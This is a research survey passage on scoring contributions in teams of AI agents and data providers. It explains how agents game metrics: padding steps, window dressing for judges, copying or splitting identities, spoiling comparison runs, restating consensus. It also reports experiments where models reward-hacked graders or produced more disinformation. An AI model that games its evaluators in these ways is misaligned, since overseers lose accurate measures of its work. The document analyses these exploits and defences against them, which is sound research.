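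Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort. It spends x on a step the evaluator scores and y on one the evaluator doesn't, and the team result is √x + 2√y. The team does best when one more unit on either step would add the same amount to the result, which requires y = 4x.

| What the agent's score depends on | x | y | Team result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √x + 2√y (the team result) | 2 | 8 | 7.07 |
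| √x + √y | 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 8 | 2 | 5.66 |
| √x only | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Scoring only the first step cuts the result by more than half, although the agent works just as hard. An agent that used only 2 units of effort, divided in the best proportion, would also achieve 3.16.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort also costs the worker something, so the employer has to choose how strongly to reward the measured activity. If the second activity can't be measured at all, the best reward per unit of measured performance is:

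α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured activities. The C terms describe how quickly the worker's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is the gain from the measured activity minus the loss from the unmeasured one. The denominator lowers the reward further if the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). If doing more of one activity makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher.

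Sometimes the best reward for a measurable task is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care, if the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's effort away from care. The proof assumes that the contractor will work some hours for a fixed wage and divide them as the client asks.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI systems. A self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward for accommodating other drivers. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Wang and Huang model an AI agent that cares partly about its score and partly about the real goal. They prove that if the score influences the agent at all and its effort is limited, the agent never gives unscored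 parts of the work more than their ideal share of effort, and usually gives them less.

They also argue that this gets worse as agents gain tools, because an evaluator has to check each tool and how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, there are 15 things to check with 5 tools and 210 with 20. An evaluator who checks only the individual tools covers a third of what needs checking with 5 tools and less than a tenth with 20.

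### Counting messages, edits or tool calls

An agent scored on its number of edits scores highest by making many small ones. If agent A writes a function correctly in one edit, and agent B writes it with a bug that takes two more edits to fix, B gets three times the credit for the same function. Preventing errors lowers an agent's count, and reading a teammate's code adds nothing to it. If the evaluator counts messages instead, an agent can send ten short ones where one would do, and has less reason to spend time on a careful document.

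A score that counts steps can also penalize unnecessary ones. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with software tools in *One Policy Is Enough*. One of their rewards is recall, the share of the required tools that the model called. A model can maximize recall by calling every available tool. Another reward, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of calls that were required. If a question needs three calls and the model makes those plus three others, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/2 and its F1 score is 2/3. But the evaluator needs a list of the correct calls, which rarely exists for an open-ended task.

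An agent can also make the right tool call just to get credit for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that run a search and then guess the answer without using what they found, a form of what *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. *OpenReward* (2025) rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct, because agents searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the judgment was rewarded. An agent that expects to be right anyway could still add a search it doesn't need.

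### Crediting the last agent to act

An evaluator might give all the credit to whoever submits the final answer, much as last-click attribution credits the last advert a customer clicked. In the complements team, where A and B can only succeed together, the one that submits gets 1 and the other gets 0. Planning, research and early documentation would earn nothing, so an informed agent would leave them to others and arrange to go last, or make a trivial change to an answer that was already finished. It would also avoid sending its own work to a checker, because the checker would then be the last to act.

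Discounting, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, produces a milder version of this effect. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that discounting gives an action more credit for outcomes that follow soon afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives 20 steps after an action counts for 12 percent of its value. An agent that prevents an error early therefore gets much less credit than one that fixes it just before the end. A discount factor of 1 removes this difference.

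### Adding up grades for steps

If the evaluator grades every step and adds up the grades, an agent can raise its total by taking more steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a few high grades can also make up for a wrong step. Cheng and colleagues saw a model learn to write introductory "thinking" steps, which earned high grades, without ever solving the problem. They propose scoring the agent by its lowest grade instead of the sum.

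| Steps taken | Grades | Sum | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sound steps | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus three easy steps | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| One wrong step and three easy ones | −0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.55 | −0.5 |

Summing the grades ranks the wrong solution above the two sound steps, and averaging them still rewards padding. Using the lowest grade resists both problems, but it gives agents a reason to take as few steps as possible, since another step can lower the score but never raise it. An agent unsure how the evaluator would grade an extra check would skip it. Cheng and colleagues' rule also gives no credit to steps after the worst one, so an agent that repaired a teammate's mistake would earn nothing for the repair.

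An agent can't raise its total reward by adding redundant messages if the evaluator divides a fixed amount among its messages, as Yang and colleagues do with the agent's Shapley value. Suppose an agent with a Shapley value of 0.6 sends two useful messages, which earn 0.30 each. If it adds a redundant one, a moderate setting of their formula gives the useful messages 0.25 each and the redundant one 0.10. The total is still 0.6, but the redundant message earns a positive reward, so training could still encourage it.

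### Letting a judge read the transcript

A judge model that reads the whole conversation can recognize useful work that a simple count would miss, but it can assess only what agents wrote down. An agent that knew this would describe its work at length, announce that it had verified the answer, and restate a teammate's finding as its own. It would neglect work that leaves little trace, such as preventing an error or checking something that turns out to be fine. Because documentation is visible, the agent might write a lot of it without making it useful.

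*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) calls effort *window dressing* when it improves what the evaluator observes without adding value. Suppose the agent in the earlier example can also spend z units on window dressing, and the judge's score is √x + 2√y + 2√z. The agent then spends 4.4 of its 10 units on window dressing, and the team result falls from 7.07 to 5.27, even though the judge values the real work correctly.

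Grading individual steps doesn't avoid this if the judge can't tell valid steps from plausible ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on such grades may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem, which an agent could satisfy by running the same test command several times.

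Their training method uses automatic checks to catch repeated commands and similar tricks, and these checks can only lower a reward. A successful run earns 1 and a failed run −1, and the grade for each stage of the work changes that by at most 0.5 after success and 0.2 after failure. Unless the checks flag a step, its reward is therefore at least 0.5 in a successful run and at most −0.8 in a failed one.

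This limit gives less protection on problems the agent always fails. The method rescales each attempt's reward by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, their rewards differ only in the stage grades and automatic penalties, and rescaling magnifies those differences however little weight the grades have.

### Scoring results instead of steps

If the evaluator correctly measures v, the result of each coalition, extra messages and claims of credit change an agent's leave-one-out or Shapley score only if they change what some coalition achieves. But the two rules can still lead agents to direct their effort differently.

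Suppose A divides its effort between x, which produces √x of work that A can deliver alone, and y, which produces 2√y of help that improves the result only when the whole team is present. A's leave-one-out score depends on √x + 2√y, so A chooses the best split. Its Shapley value gives full weight to √x but only 1/n of the weight to 2√y, because A gets credit for the help only in orders where A joins last. In a team of two, A's Shapley value depends on √x + √y, and the team's result is 6.71. In a team of four, it depends on √x + 0.5√y, and the result is 5.66. The Shapley value can therefore lead agents to neglect helping, even when the evaluator measures every result perfectly.

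To solve the multitask problem, a score has to reflect everything the team values, in the right proportions, but it doesn't have to report each aspect separately. The leave-one-out score is a single number, and it produces the best split here. It is a counterexample to Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score can't solve the problem because one number can't describe many aspects of quality.

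Measuring v that completely is difficult. If v is the share of tests that a program passes today, it leaves out documentation that would help another agent next month. An agent can also inflate v if it is a judge's score, such as the rubric grade that Yang and colleagues allow. Suppose A's persuasive writing adds 0.2 to the judge's grade for every coalition that includes A. All of A's marginal contributions rise by 0.2, so its score rises by 0.2 under every semivalue, including leave-one-out and Shapley, while the other agents' scores don't change. Under equal division in a team of four, each agent, including A, gains only 0.05.

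Wang and Huang conjecture that agents start to undermine the evaluation once they are capable enough, because real work has diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of effort put into misleading the judge adds 0.25 to the agent's score. An agent that has divided 10 units of real work in the best proportion would gain about 0.35 from another unit, which is more than it would gain by misleading the judge. After 20 units, another unit of real work adds less than 0.25. An agent with 40 units would therefore put 20 into misleading the judge, and the team would get no more from it than from an agent with 20.

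### Weakening the individual score

If the evaluator can't measure everything that matters, it can give the individual score less weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual projects when employees also work on a joint project and the employer can't tell who contributed to it. Employees would shift their attention from the joint project to the individual ones.

In the effort example, suppose the evaluator combines the score for √x with the full team result. With equal weights, the agent's reward depends on √x + √y, and the team result rises from 3.16 to 6.71. If the individual score has a quarter of the weight, the result is 7.02, close to the best possible. This works in training, where every agent's reward can include the full team result. When the reward is money, the agents have to share it. In a team of four where each agent gets a quarter of the shared part, equal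 weights produce a result of only 5.28.

A fully shared reward removes the incentive to favour scored steps, but the evaluator cannot use it to tell who contributed, because an idle agent gets the same reward as a busy one. If agents prefer to avoid effort and four of them split the reward equally, each gains only a quarter of what its effort adds, so it has a reason to do less. The evaluator could record individual scores without rewarding them, but agents would again have an incentive to inflate those scores once the evaluator used them to decide which agents to keep.

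Shared rewards also make training slower, as they did in Wolpert and colleagues' bar simulation. Zhang describes the same problem within a single run. A common training method gives every action the same credit, so choosing the right tool earns no more credit than formatting the output.

Another solution, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. An evaluator could score a programming agent on hidden tests and have a second agent, rewarded only for the team result, review and document the code. The programmer's score would then give the reviewer no reason to neglect its work. But this works only for tasks that different agents can do, and preventing bugs can't be separated from writing the code.

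## Simulated attacks on contribution scores

Most computational tests of these manipulations come from data markets and federated learning. In a data market, a buyer pays for a trained model or a forecast, and the market divides the payment among the sellers whose data went into it. In federated learning, many clients train one model together. Each client trains on its own records and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. In both settings, v(S) is usually the accuracy of a model trained on the data of coalition S. Sellers and clients supply data but don't act on one another's work, so these experiments cover copying and false names well but barely cover sabotage.

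### Penalizing similar contributions

In the substitutes team, A raises its Shapley total from 1/2 to 2/3 by copying itself. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use the same example to motivate a penalty. They multiply each seller's Shapley value by a factor that shrinks as its data gets more similar to everyone else's:

payment to i = Shapleyᵢ × exp(−λ × Σ simᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all other sellers j. The similarity simᵢⱼ ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, A and B each get 1/(2e), or 0.184, if both are honest. If A adds a copy, every identity matches two others instead of one, and A's total falls to 2/(3e²), or 0.090.

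Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how strong a penalty has to be. Let f(x) be the factor for a seller whose similarities to the others add up to x. The penalty makes copying unprofitable if and only if, for every number of copies c:

(c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x)

A factor that halves the payment for each identical rival just meets this condition.

The penalty also falls on honest sellers whose data is naturally similar. Suppose ten hospitals supply scans of their own patients, and every pair of data sets has a similarity of 0.9. Each hospital's similarities to the other nine add up to 8.1, so the halving penalty leaves it with 2^−8.1, or about 0.4 percent, of its Shapley value. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an incentive to supply data that nobody else has. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable, because a market that treats sellers anonymously can't both pay out all its revenue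 and make copying unprofitable. The penalty also doesn't prevent pure splits, since the two halves of a data set needn't resemble each other.

### Charging each identity for what it gains

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object that the similarity penalty cuts honest sellers' pay. In their market, everyone who supplies data also buys the finished model, so an extra identity costs money. Let G(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on coalition S's data. Each identity i pays for its own improvement, G(N) − G(i). The market then divides the pool of payments in proportion to Shapley values, which it calculates from a new value function:

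v(S) = G(S) + Σ [G(S) − G(j)]

The sum runs over the members j of S, so a coalition's value includes what each member gains from joining it.

Suppose A and B each reach an accuracy of 0.5 alone and 1 together. Each pays 0.5 into a pool and gets half of the pool back, so both break even. If A adds a copy, the three identities pay 1.5 in total. A's two identities pay 1 and get back 0.7, so A loses 0.3 and B gains 0.3.

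The calculation is the same if the second identity is an honest newcomer who happens to have the same data as A. A and the newcomer then lose 0.15 each, although both also get a better model. So this defence, too, penalises honest contributors whose data is similar.

The proof that agents gain nothing by copying data assumes that copies leave the model unchanged and that each data set adds at least as much to a larger pool as to a smaller one. The second assumption is the opposite of diminishing returns, which are typical of training data. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this assumption is sufficient for their proof but not necessary.

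One test of the market used images of handwritten digits. One party held images of 0 and 8, while another held images of 2 and 8 and added up to four copies of itself. When the value function v was accuracy alone, the second party's total Shapley value rose as it added copies. With the new value function, its total stayed equal to the honest party's. In a separate test with ten parties, adding up to 50 copies of one party's images lowered the model's overall accuracy only slightly, so the assumption that copies leave the model unchanged held approximately.

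An agent in a programming team usually has no use of its own for the result, so the evaluator couldn't charge it for an improvement and would have to charge a plain fee per identity instead.

### Crediting only what the model uses

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) keeps the Shapley value but changes how the market calculates v, the score of a coalition. Sellers supply variables for a forecast, such as the recent output of nearby wind farms, and the market fits one regression to all of them. To score a coalition, it must fill in the variables that the coalition lacks. Earlier markets estimated the missing variables from the ones present. A copy then earns credit because the market can use it to estimate the original, even if the regression ignores the copy.

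Falconer and colleagues instead draw values for the missing variables from their usual range, regardless of the other variables' values, which is known in causal inference as an intervention. A variable then earns credit only if the regression gives it weight. If a copy is the original plus random noise, the regression gives it no weight, so the copy earns nothing and everyone else's pay stays the same.

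Their market also pays out all its revenue, which seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues' proof. The noise explains the difference, because it allows the regression to distinguish the original from the copy. An ordinary regression can't distinguish between two exact copies, and anonymous sellers of identical data have to get equal pay.

The test used simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought forecasts, and six sold data. The researchers excluded the other two because their data was nearly the same as the buyer's. One seller then added four copies of its data. With the older method of filling in variables, it earned more than any other seller, and four of the others earned less than before. With the new method, nobody's pay changed. The similarity penalty made copying unprofitable, but it also greatly reduced that seller's pay when it didn't copy,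 because neighbouring farms have similar output. Under the Banzhaf value, the seller's pay stayed the same with one copy and fell with more.

Falconer and colleagues also point out that a similarity penalty lets a spiteful seller hurt a rival. In the substitutes team with λ = 1, A's copy halves A's own pay but cuts B's by three-quarters, from 0.184 to 0.045. If the evaluator keeps only the highest-ranked agents, A might accept its own loss.

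Their own rule can still penalise honest sellers whose data is similar. A seller whose data is a noisier version of a neighbour's gets nothing, although that data could serve as a backup. The rule also tests the regression on unlikely combinations, such as a gale at one farm and calm air next door. Scores for strongly correlated variables can therefore be unreliable when there are few observations, though this improves as data accumulates.

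For a team of language-model agents, the nearest equivalent to inspecting regression weights is tracing which messages the final answer relied on, as Jiang and colleagues do. But if two agents reported the same finding, the trace may not show which report mattered.

### A benchmark with eight providers

Burnat and Davidson built DataMarket-Gym, a benchmark that runs the same attacks against many scoring rules. In its main test, eight providers, one attacker and seven honest, each supply 60 examples for a four-category classification task. The pure split uses three identities, and the copying attack adds duplicates under extra names. To check whether a rule detects bad data, the benchmark instead has the attacker mislabel some of its examples. The table shows the average manipulation gain over 50 runs.

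| Rule | Pure split in three | Copies | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 2.40 | 2.39 | 0.98 |
| Equal payment per example | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| Beta-Shapley | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.45 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Beta-Shapley is a semivalue whose weights, in the version tested here, lie between those of Shapley and Banzhaf. Slightly altered copies gave the same gains as exact ones under every rule except leave-one-out, where the gain was 0.40. The leave-one-out averages mean little because their standard errors range from 0.36 to 0.47.

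The gain under equal division matches the formula for splitting, which gives 8 × 3/10 = 2.4. Under the Shapley rule, splits into two, three and four identities gave gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78, which are smaller than the 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 given by the formula for indispensable agents. Providers in this task can partly replace one another, so a split creates fewer indispensable parts.

Paying per example removes any gain from pure splits but barely penalizes bad data. A provider that mislabels its examples keeps 98 percent of its pay, compared with 57 percent under Shapley and 20 percent under raw Banzhaf. Raw Banzhaf does best overall in this test, which doesn't include normalized Banzhaf.

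The Shapley results don't depend much on the details of the task. With six or eight providers and categories that were easier or harder to tell apart, the gain from copying stayed between 1.69 and 1.81. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a provider that tailored its attack to the scoring rule might gain more.

### Grouping contributions before scoring them

Burnat and Davidson's defence scores groups of similar contributions instead of identities. The evaluator links any two contributions that seem to come from the same source, using evidence such as matching files, similar content or account records. Contributions connected by a chain of links form one group. The evaluator replaces duplicates within each group with a single representative, calculates the group's Shapley value, and divides that value among the group's identities.

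An attack that leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged gains nothing under any semivalue, provided the links are right and the division within groups doesn't reward extra names. The next table shows how well the defence worked with three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence for grouping | Pure split in three | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary Shapley) | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| True ownership | 1.00 | 0.96 |
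| Source labels on the examples | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of content | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Source labels and similarity expose copies but not pure splits. Only knowledge of who owns each identity removes the gain from those.

False links can make the defence worse than having none. In one test, Burnat and Davidson started from the correct groups and added false links between different providers at random. Without the defence, copying gave a gain of 1.71. With it, the gain was 0.96 when there were no false links, but rose to 1.43 when a tenth of the possible false links were present, 1.89 at a fifth and 2.46 at two-fifths. Missing links did much less harm. With two-fifths of the correct links missing and no false ones, the gain was 1.13.

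False links do so much damage because this version divides each group's score equally among the identities in it. An attacker that shares a group with one honest provider gets half of the score under one name and three-quarters under three. Once false links connect everybody, the whole market is one group and the rule becomes equal division, which has a gain of about 2.4.

Dividing a group's score according to how many distinct examples each identity supplied works better. With a fifth of the possible false links present, this lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 for copying and from 1.82 to 0.84 for a pure split. But when two identities submit the same example, the evaluator has to decide which one owns it.

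False links also hurt honest providers, because the evaluator treats their separate contributions as one. As the rate of false links rose from 0 to 40%, the total error in payments grew from 0.015 to 0.32.

The defence also protects only the payments. If the final model trains on everything the providers submitted, ten copies of an example still count ten times in training.

### Images and text

Burnat and Davidson repeated the test with real images and news articles. They ran it ten times, using four providers with 50 examples each. A standard neural network turned each image or article into a list of numbers, and the evaluator measured the similarity between lists. Under ordinary Shapley, adding slightly altered copies gave a gain of 1.07 for images and 1.72 for text. Grouping by true ownership reduced both to 1.00.

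When the evaluator had to rely on similarity, the right threshold depended on the data. For images, the defence worked if the evaluator linked only examples with a similarity of at least 0.90. For text, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but thresholds of 0.95 and above gave a gain of 1.78, slightly worse than no defence. The attacker had added the same amount of noise to both kinds of copies, but the numbers representing text are much smaller, so the noise changed them more. An altered text copy had a similarity of only about 0.92 to its original, compared with about 0.9998 for an altered image copy.

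A threshold that is too low links honest providers by chaining: one provider's example resembles another's, which resembles a third's, until everyone is in the same group. Burnat and Davidson propose simulating this before using the defence, to find thresholds high enough to avoid chaining and low enough to catch altered copies. Their calibration on film reviews gave a range of 0.78 to 0.92. Within that range, the defence reduced the gain from 1.90 to 1.01.

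They then predicted that any threshold above 0.78 would work for a new set of images. Thresholds of 0.80 and above gave a gain of 1.00, meaning no increase, while a threshold of 0.65 gave 2.00. But ordinary Shapley also gave 1.00 on these images, so there was no gain to prevent. The test shows that a high enough threshold does no harm, but one set too low can create a gain where none existed. Equal division would again give 2.00, since three identities in a market of six get half of the payment instead of a quarter.

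One larger reported run used text, with eight providers and 100 examples each. Under ordinary Shapley, the gains were 3.30 for copying and 3.96 for a pure split. If extra data never lowered accuracy, a provider using three identities in a market of eight could gain at most 2.4. Both gains were higher, so either some data made the model worse or the estimates were off, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

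Using similarity to detect copies would be risky in a team of language-model agents. Two honest agents that run the same model with similar instructions often produce similar messages, so the evaluator might mistake one for a copy of the other.

### Submitting what the team will produce anyway

An agent can also inflate its score under a single name by submitting work that looks better than its own. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested this in federated learning with a client that had poor data and knew how the server scored contributions. The client submitted an update that resembled the joint model it expected the server to produce, in effect copying its teammates' combined work instead of submitting an update learned from its own data.

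The simulated attacks targeted five scoring methods. Two calculate Shapley values or leave-one-out scores from the clients' updates in each round of training. A third measures the accuracy of each client's own model. The other two measure how similar each client's update is to the combined update.

Most of the tests had ten clients, and the attacker was the one with the lowest honest score. In one test, where the server scored accuracy on small photographs, the attacker rose from last place to second. Xu and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 10 to 50 under two of the methods, and the attacker finished first in 14 of 18 settings. Its manipulation gain ranged from 1.06 to 1.54 when the server scored accuracy, and from 1.97 to 9.7 when it scored similarity. The largest gain came with 50 clients who had unequal amounts of data, where the attacker's share of the credit rose from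 0.7 to 6.4 percent.

The attacks barely reduced the joint model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues report a maximum loss of about 1 percent, although their results include a drop from 71.8 to 70.4 percent. In several settings accuracy rose because the attacker's poor data no longer affected the model. An evaluator who watched only the team result would therefore not notice the attacks.

None of the six defences tested worked. Four of them (Multi-Krum, Trimmed-Mean, FABA and Sniper) look for updates that differ from the rest, and a fifth, FoolsGold, looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike over time. The sixth picks a client at random, which caught the attacker 10 percent of the time. The other five did worse, catching it at most about 3 percent of the time, even though the server was given the number of attackers. The attacker's update was similar enough to the others to look normal,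 but not similar enough to look like a duplicate.

Scoring language-model agents by how well their messages agree with the team's final answer would create a similar incentive. An agent could wait for a consensus to form and then restate it. Replaying the run without that agent would expose this, since the others would reach the same answer. The leave-one-out method that Xu and colleagues attacked only removes one client's update from a single round, without replaying the training, so it keeps a joint model that every client has already helped to train.

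### Misbehaving in the comparison runs

Retraining the model for each coalition gives clients another way to inflate their scores. Clients in federated learning don't share their raw data, so the server must trust each client to use the right records in every run. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, point out that a client can improve its data in runs where a good result raises its score and spoil it in runs where a good result lowers the score. The full model is already trained by then, so the attack doesn't affect the team result.

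A client has a reason to spoil runs if the server scores its data in several blocks and adds up the scores. Suppose client A owns two blocks, the full model is right 90 percent of the time, and removing either block lowers that to 89 percent. A's honest leave-one-out total is then 0.02. When one block is removed, A still takes part in the comparison run with its other block. If A spoils that block in both comparison runs and accuracy falls to 50 percent each time, its total rises to 0.80, a manipulation gain of 40.

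In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the attack raised a client's Shapley value by up to 210 percent (a manipulation gain of 3.1) and leave-one-out scores by up to four orders of magnitude. Without manipulation, leave-one-out scores are often close to zero, so a modest drop in a comparison run's result can multiply them many times.

Zheng and colleagues then worked out which rules resist the attack, considering only rules that are weighted sums of coalition results. To resist it, a rule must not reward a client for a bad result in a run that includes that client. They propose one such rule, Truth-Shapley, and prove that it is the only rule that makes honesty each client's best strategy while satisfying a chosen set of fairness axioms.

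If the server scores each client as a whole, the client has no incentive to spoil runs. Leave-one-out then uses only one comparison run, which the client cannot spoil because it is absent, and the Shapley value rewards the client for good results in every run it joins. The same is true when an evaluator scores agents one at a time. But an orchestrator that collects its sub-agents' scores is like a client with several blocks. It takes part in the run that leaves out one of its sub-agents and gains if that run fails, so it only has to notice that a sub-agent is missing to know when to spoil a run.

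### Exploiting shortcuts in attribution

Retraining a large model for every coalition takes too much computation, so many developers use data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's outputs. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested two ways for a data provider to inflate these estimates, on image classification and text generation. One, which uses knowledge of the kind of data the model will train on, raised the provider's compensation by at least 200 percent. The other, which exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to rate unusual examples as influential, raised compensation by 185 to 643 percent.

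Unusual contributions could mislead an evaluator of agent teams in the same way. If a scoring method gives more credit to messages that differ from the others, an agent can raise its score by sending odd messages instead of useful ones. Rerunning the task without the message would be a better test, but it would take more computation.

The party that pays can also manipulate attribution. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) considers a model developer that must pay authors according to how much their work influenced its model's output. An independent third party calculates the attribution, and the developer can't alter the authors' data or the attribution method. But the developer can still train the model in a way that keeps the benefit of the authors' work while shifting the measured credit to data it doesn't have to pay for. A company that pays outside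 agents by contribution, but pays nothing for its own agents' work, would have a similar incentive to arrange the team so that its own agents seem to matter more.

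## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

In the simulated attacks on data markets, researchers programmed each manipulation in advance. Language-model agents could discover manipulations themselves, either because training rewards whatever raises their scores or because somebody tells them how scoring works. In a 2026 course project at Stanford, Park studied the effect of training by changing only the credit rule.

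### Three agents and a weaker judge

Park's agents were three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained separately. They discussed coding problems in a group chat for up to eight turns and submitted one program. A 3-billion-parameter model read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only source of reward. This judge was not given the tests for the code. Park ran the tests to find out which programs worked, but kept the results out of training.

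The three credit rules turned the judge's score into individual rewards differently. Under the shared reward, every agent got the whole score. Under direct grading, the judge also gave each agent its own grade. Under counterfactual credit, Park replaced one agent's contribution with a newly sampled one, kept the others fixed, and rewarded the agent with the difference between the two scores. After 240 training steps, Park tested the teams on 50 new problems. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

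| Reward | Judge's score | True pass rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, direct grading | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The gap under counterfactual credit is smaller than the gap under the shared reward by about 2.6 standard errors, and smaller than the gap under direct grading by about 4, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. True pass rates under counterfactual credit and the shared reward differ by only 1.5 standard errors, so it is less certain that counterfactual credit produced better programs.

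The judge gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for working ones. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 on 40.5 percent of tasks, but gave a working program less than 0.5 on only 1.3 percent. In one case it gave 0.8 to a program that was supposed to count every occurrence of a string but missed the overlapping ones. Agents could therefore raise their reward with plausible code and a discussion that sounded careful.

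Counterfactual credit may have discouraged agents from overselling their work because the replacement came from the same agent. If an agent always describes its work persuasively, so does its replacement, and the subtraction cancels the benefit. A leave-one-out score that removed the agent altogether wouldn't cancel it.

Another possible explanation is that counterfactual credit weakened the agents' learning updates. Park describes multiplying each agent's credit by a shared measure of how well the run went compared with other attempts at the same problem, and counterfactual credits are usually smaller than the scores because each is the difference between two scores. But the true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13 with counterfactual credit and 0.15 with the shared reward, so the agents with counterfactual credit hadn't simply learned less.

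Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the original model. This changed the judge's score by at most 0.03 in any team, and Park concludes that there was little free-riding. However, replacing a free-rider would also leave the score unchanged, so the result shows only that no agent was hard to replace, as in the substitutes team.

Park checked whether agents were holding back by comparing what each one contributed alone and in its team. The difference was 0.43 under the shared reward, 0.37 under counterfactual credit and 0.26 under direct grading. It was 0.33 for the single agent, which had no teammates to leave the work to, so these figures give no clear sign of holding back. The wording of the chats was more informative, since a simple text classifier could use it to tell whether a run's gap was in the upper or lower half with 67 to 74 percent accuracy, compared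 with 50 percent for guessing.

The experiment is a student project with one pair of models, one kind of task and a small test set. It also doesn't test most of the manipulations in the earlier sections. The agents believed their chat was private, and nobody told them the credit rule. They couldn't register extra names, and Park didn't measure whether the agents made their teammates depend on them.

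Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, also trained language-model teams with counterfactual credit, but they estimated it without comparison runs. They fitted a regression that predicts the team's reward from each agent's action, then used it to estimate what other actions would have earned. On Python problems, their teams lost 61 percent less reward while learning than teams whose agents all got the same credit. These experiments measured learning and the accuracy of credit, so Park's remains the closest test of whether the credit rule affects gaming.

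### Adding up grades during training

Cheng and colleagues measured how summing an agent's step grades affects its training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a second model grading each step. One agent produced all the steps, so interaction within a team could not affect the results.

When the reward was the sum of the grades, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. When the reward was the lowest grade, the average rose to 49.3, but at around step 270 of training, the grades rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model, which had an incentive to use as few steps as possible in its answers, learned to write only "Thank you" or nothing at all. The grading model gave these empty answers high grades because it judged each step of an answer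 without access to what came next.

Checking some of the final answers helped more than changing the formula alone. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and kept the lowest-grade rule, training stayed stable and the average reached 53.3. Even with these checks, a model trained with twice as much weight on the step grades began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

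*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same lowest-grade method with other graders. With a conventionally trained grader, one 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, and a smaller one lasted several hundred. Another model eventually exploited both the conventional grader and one trained without labelled steps.

Cheng and colleagues' rule gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's grade, which would cause a further problem in a team. If agent A writes a sound plan and B then makes a serious mistake, A would get the same low reward as B. A could protect its score by avoiding weak teammates or by acting after the mistake.

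### Competing for approval

Training can also make agents less honest when an audience chooses between them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They instructed both models to stay truthful. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities compared two messages at a time, and each model learned from the message most readers preferred.

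El and Zou tested two training methods on Qwen and Llama and measured five kinds of harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of method, model and kind of content, often by less than one percentage point. The clearest effect was on Qwen's social media posts. After training that included predicting readers' comments, Qwen won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. But the same training made Llama's posts more popular while reducing the share containing disinformation from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

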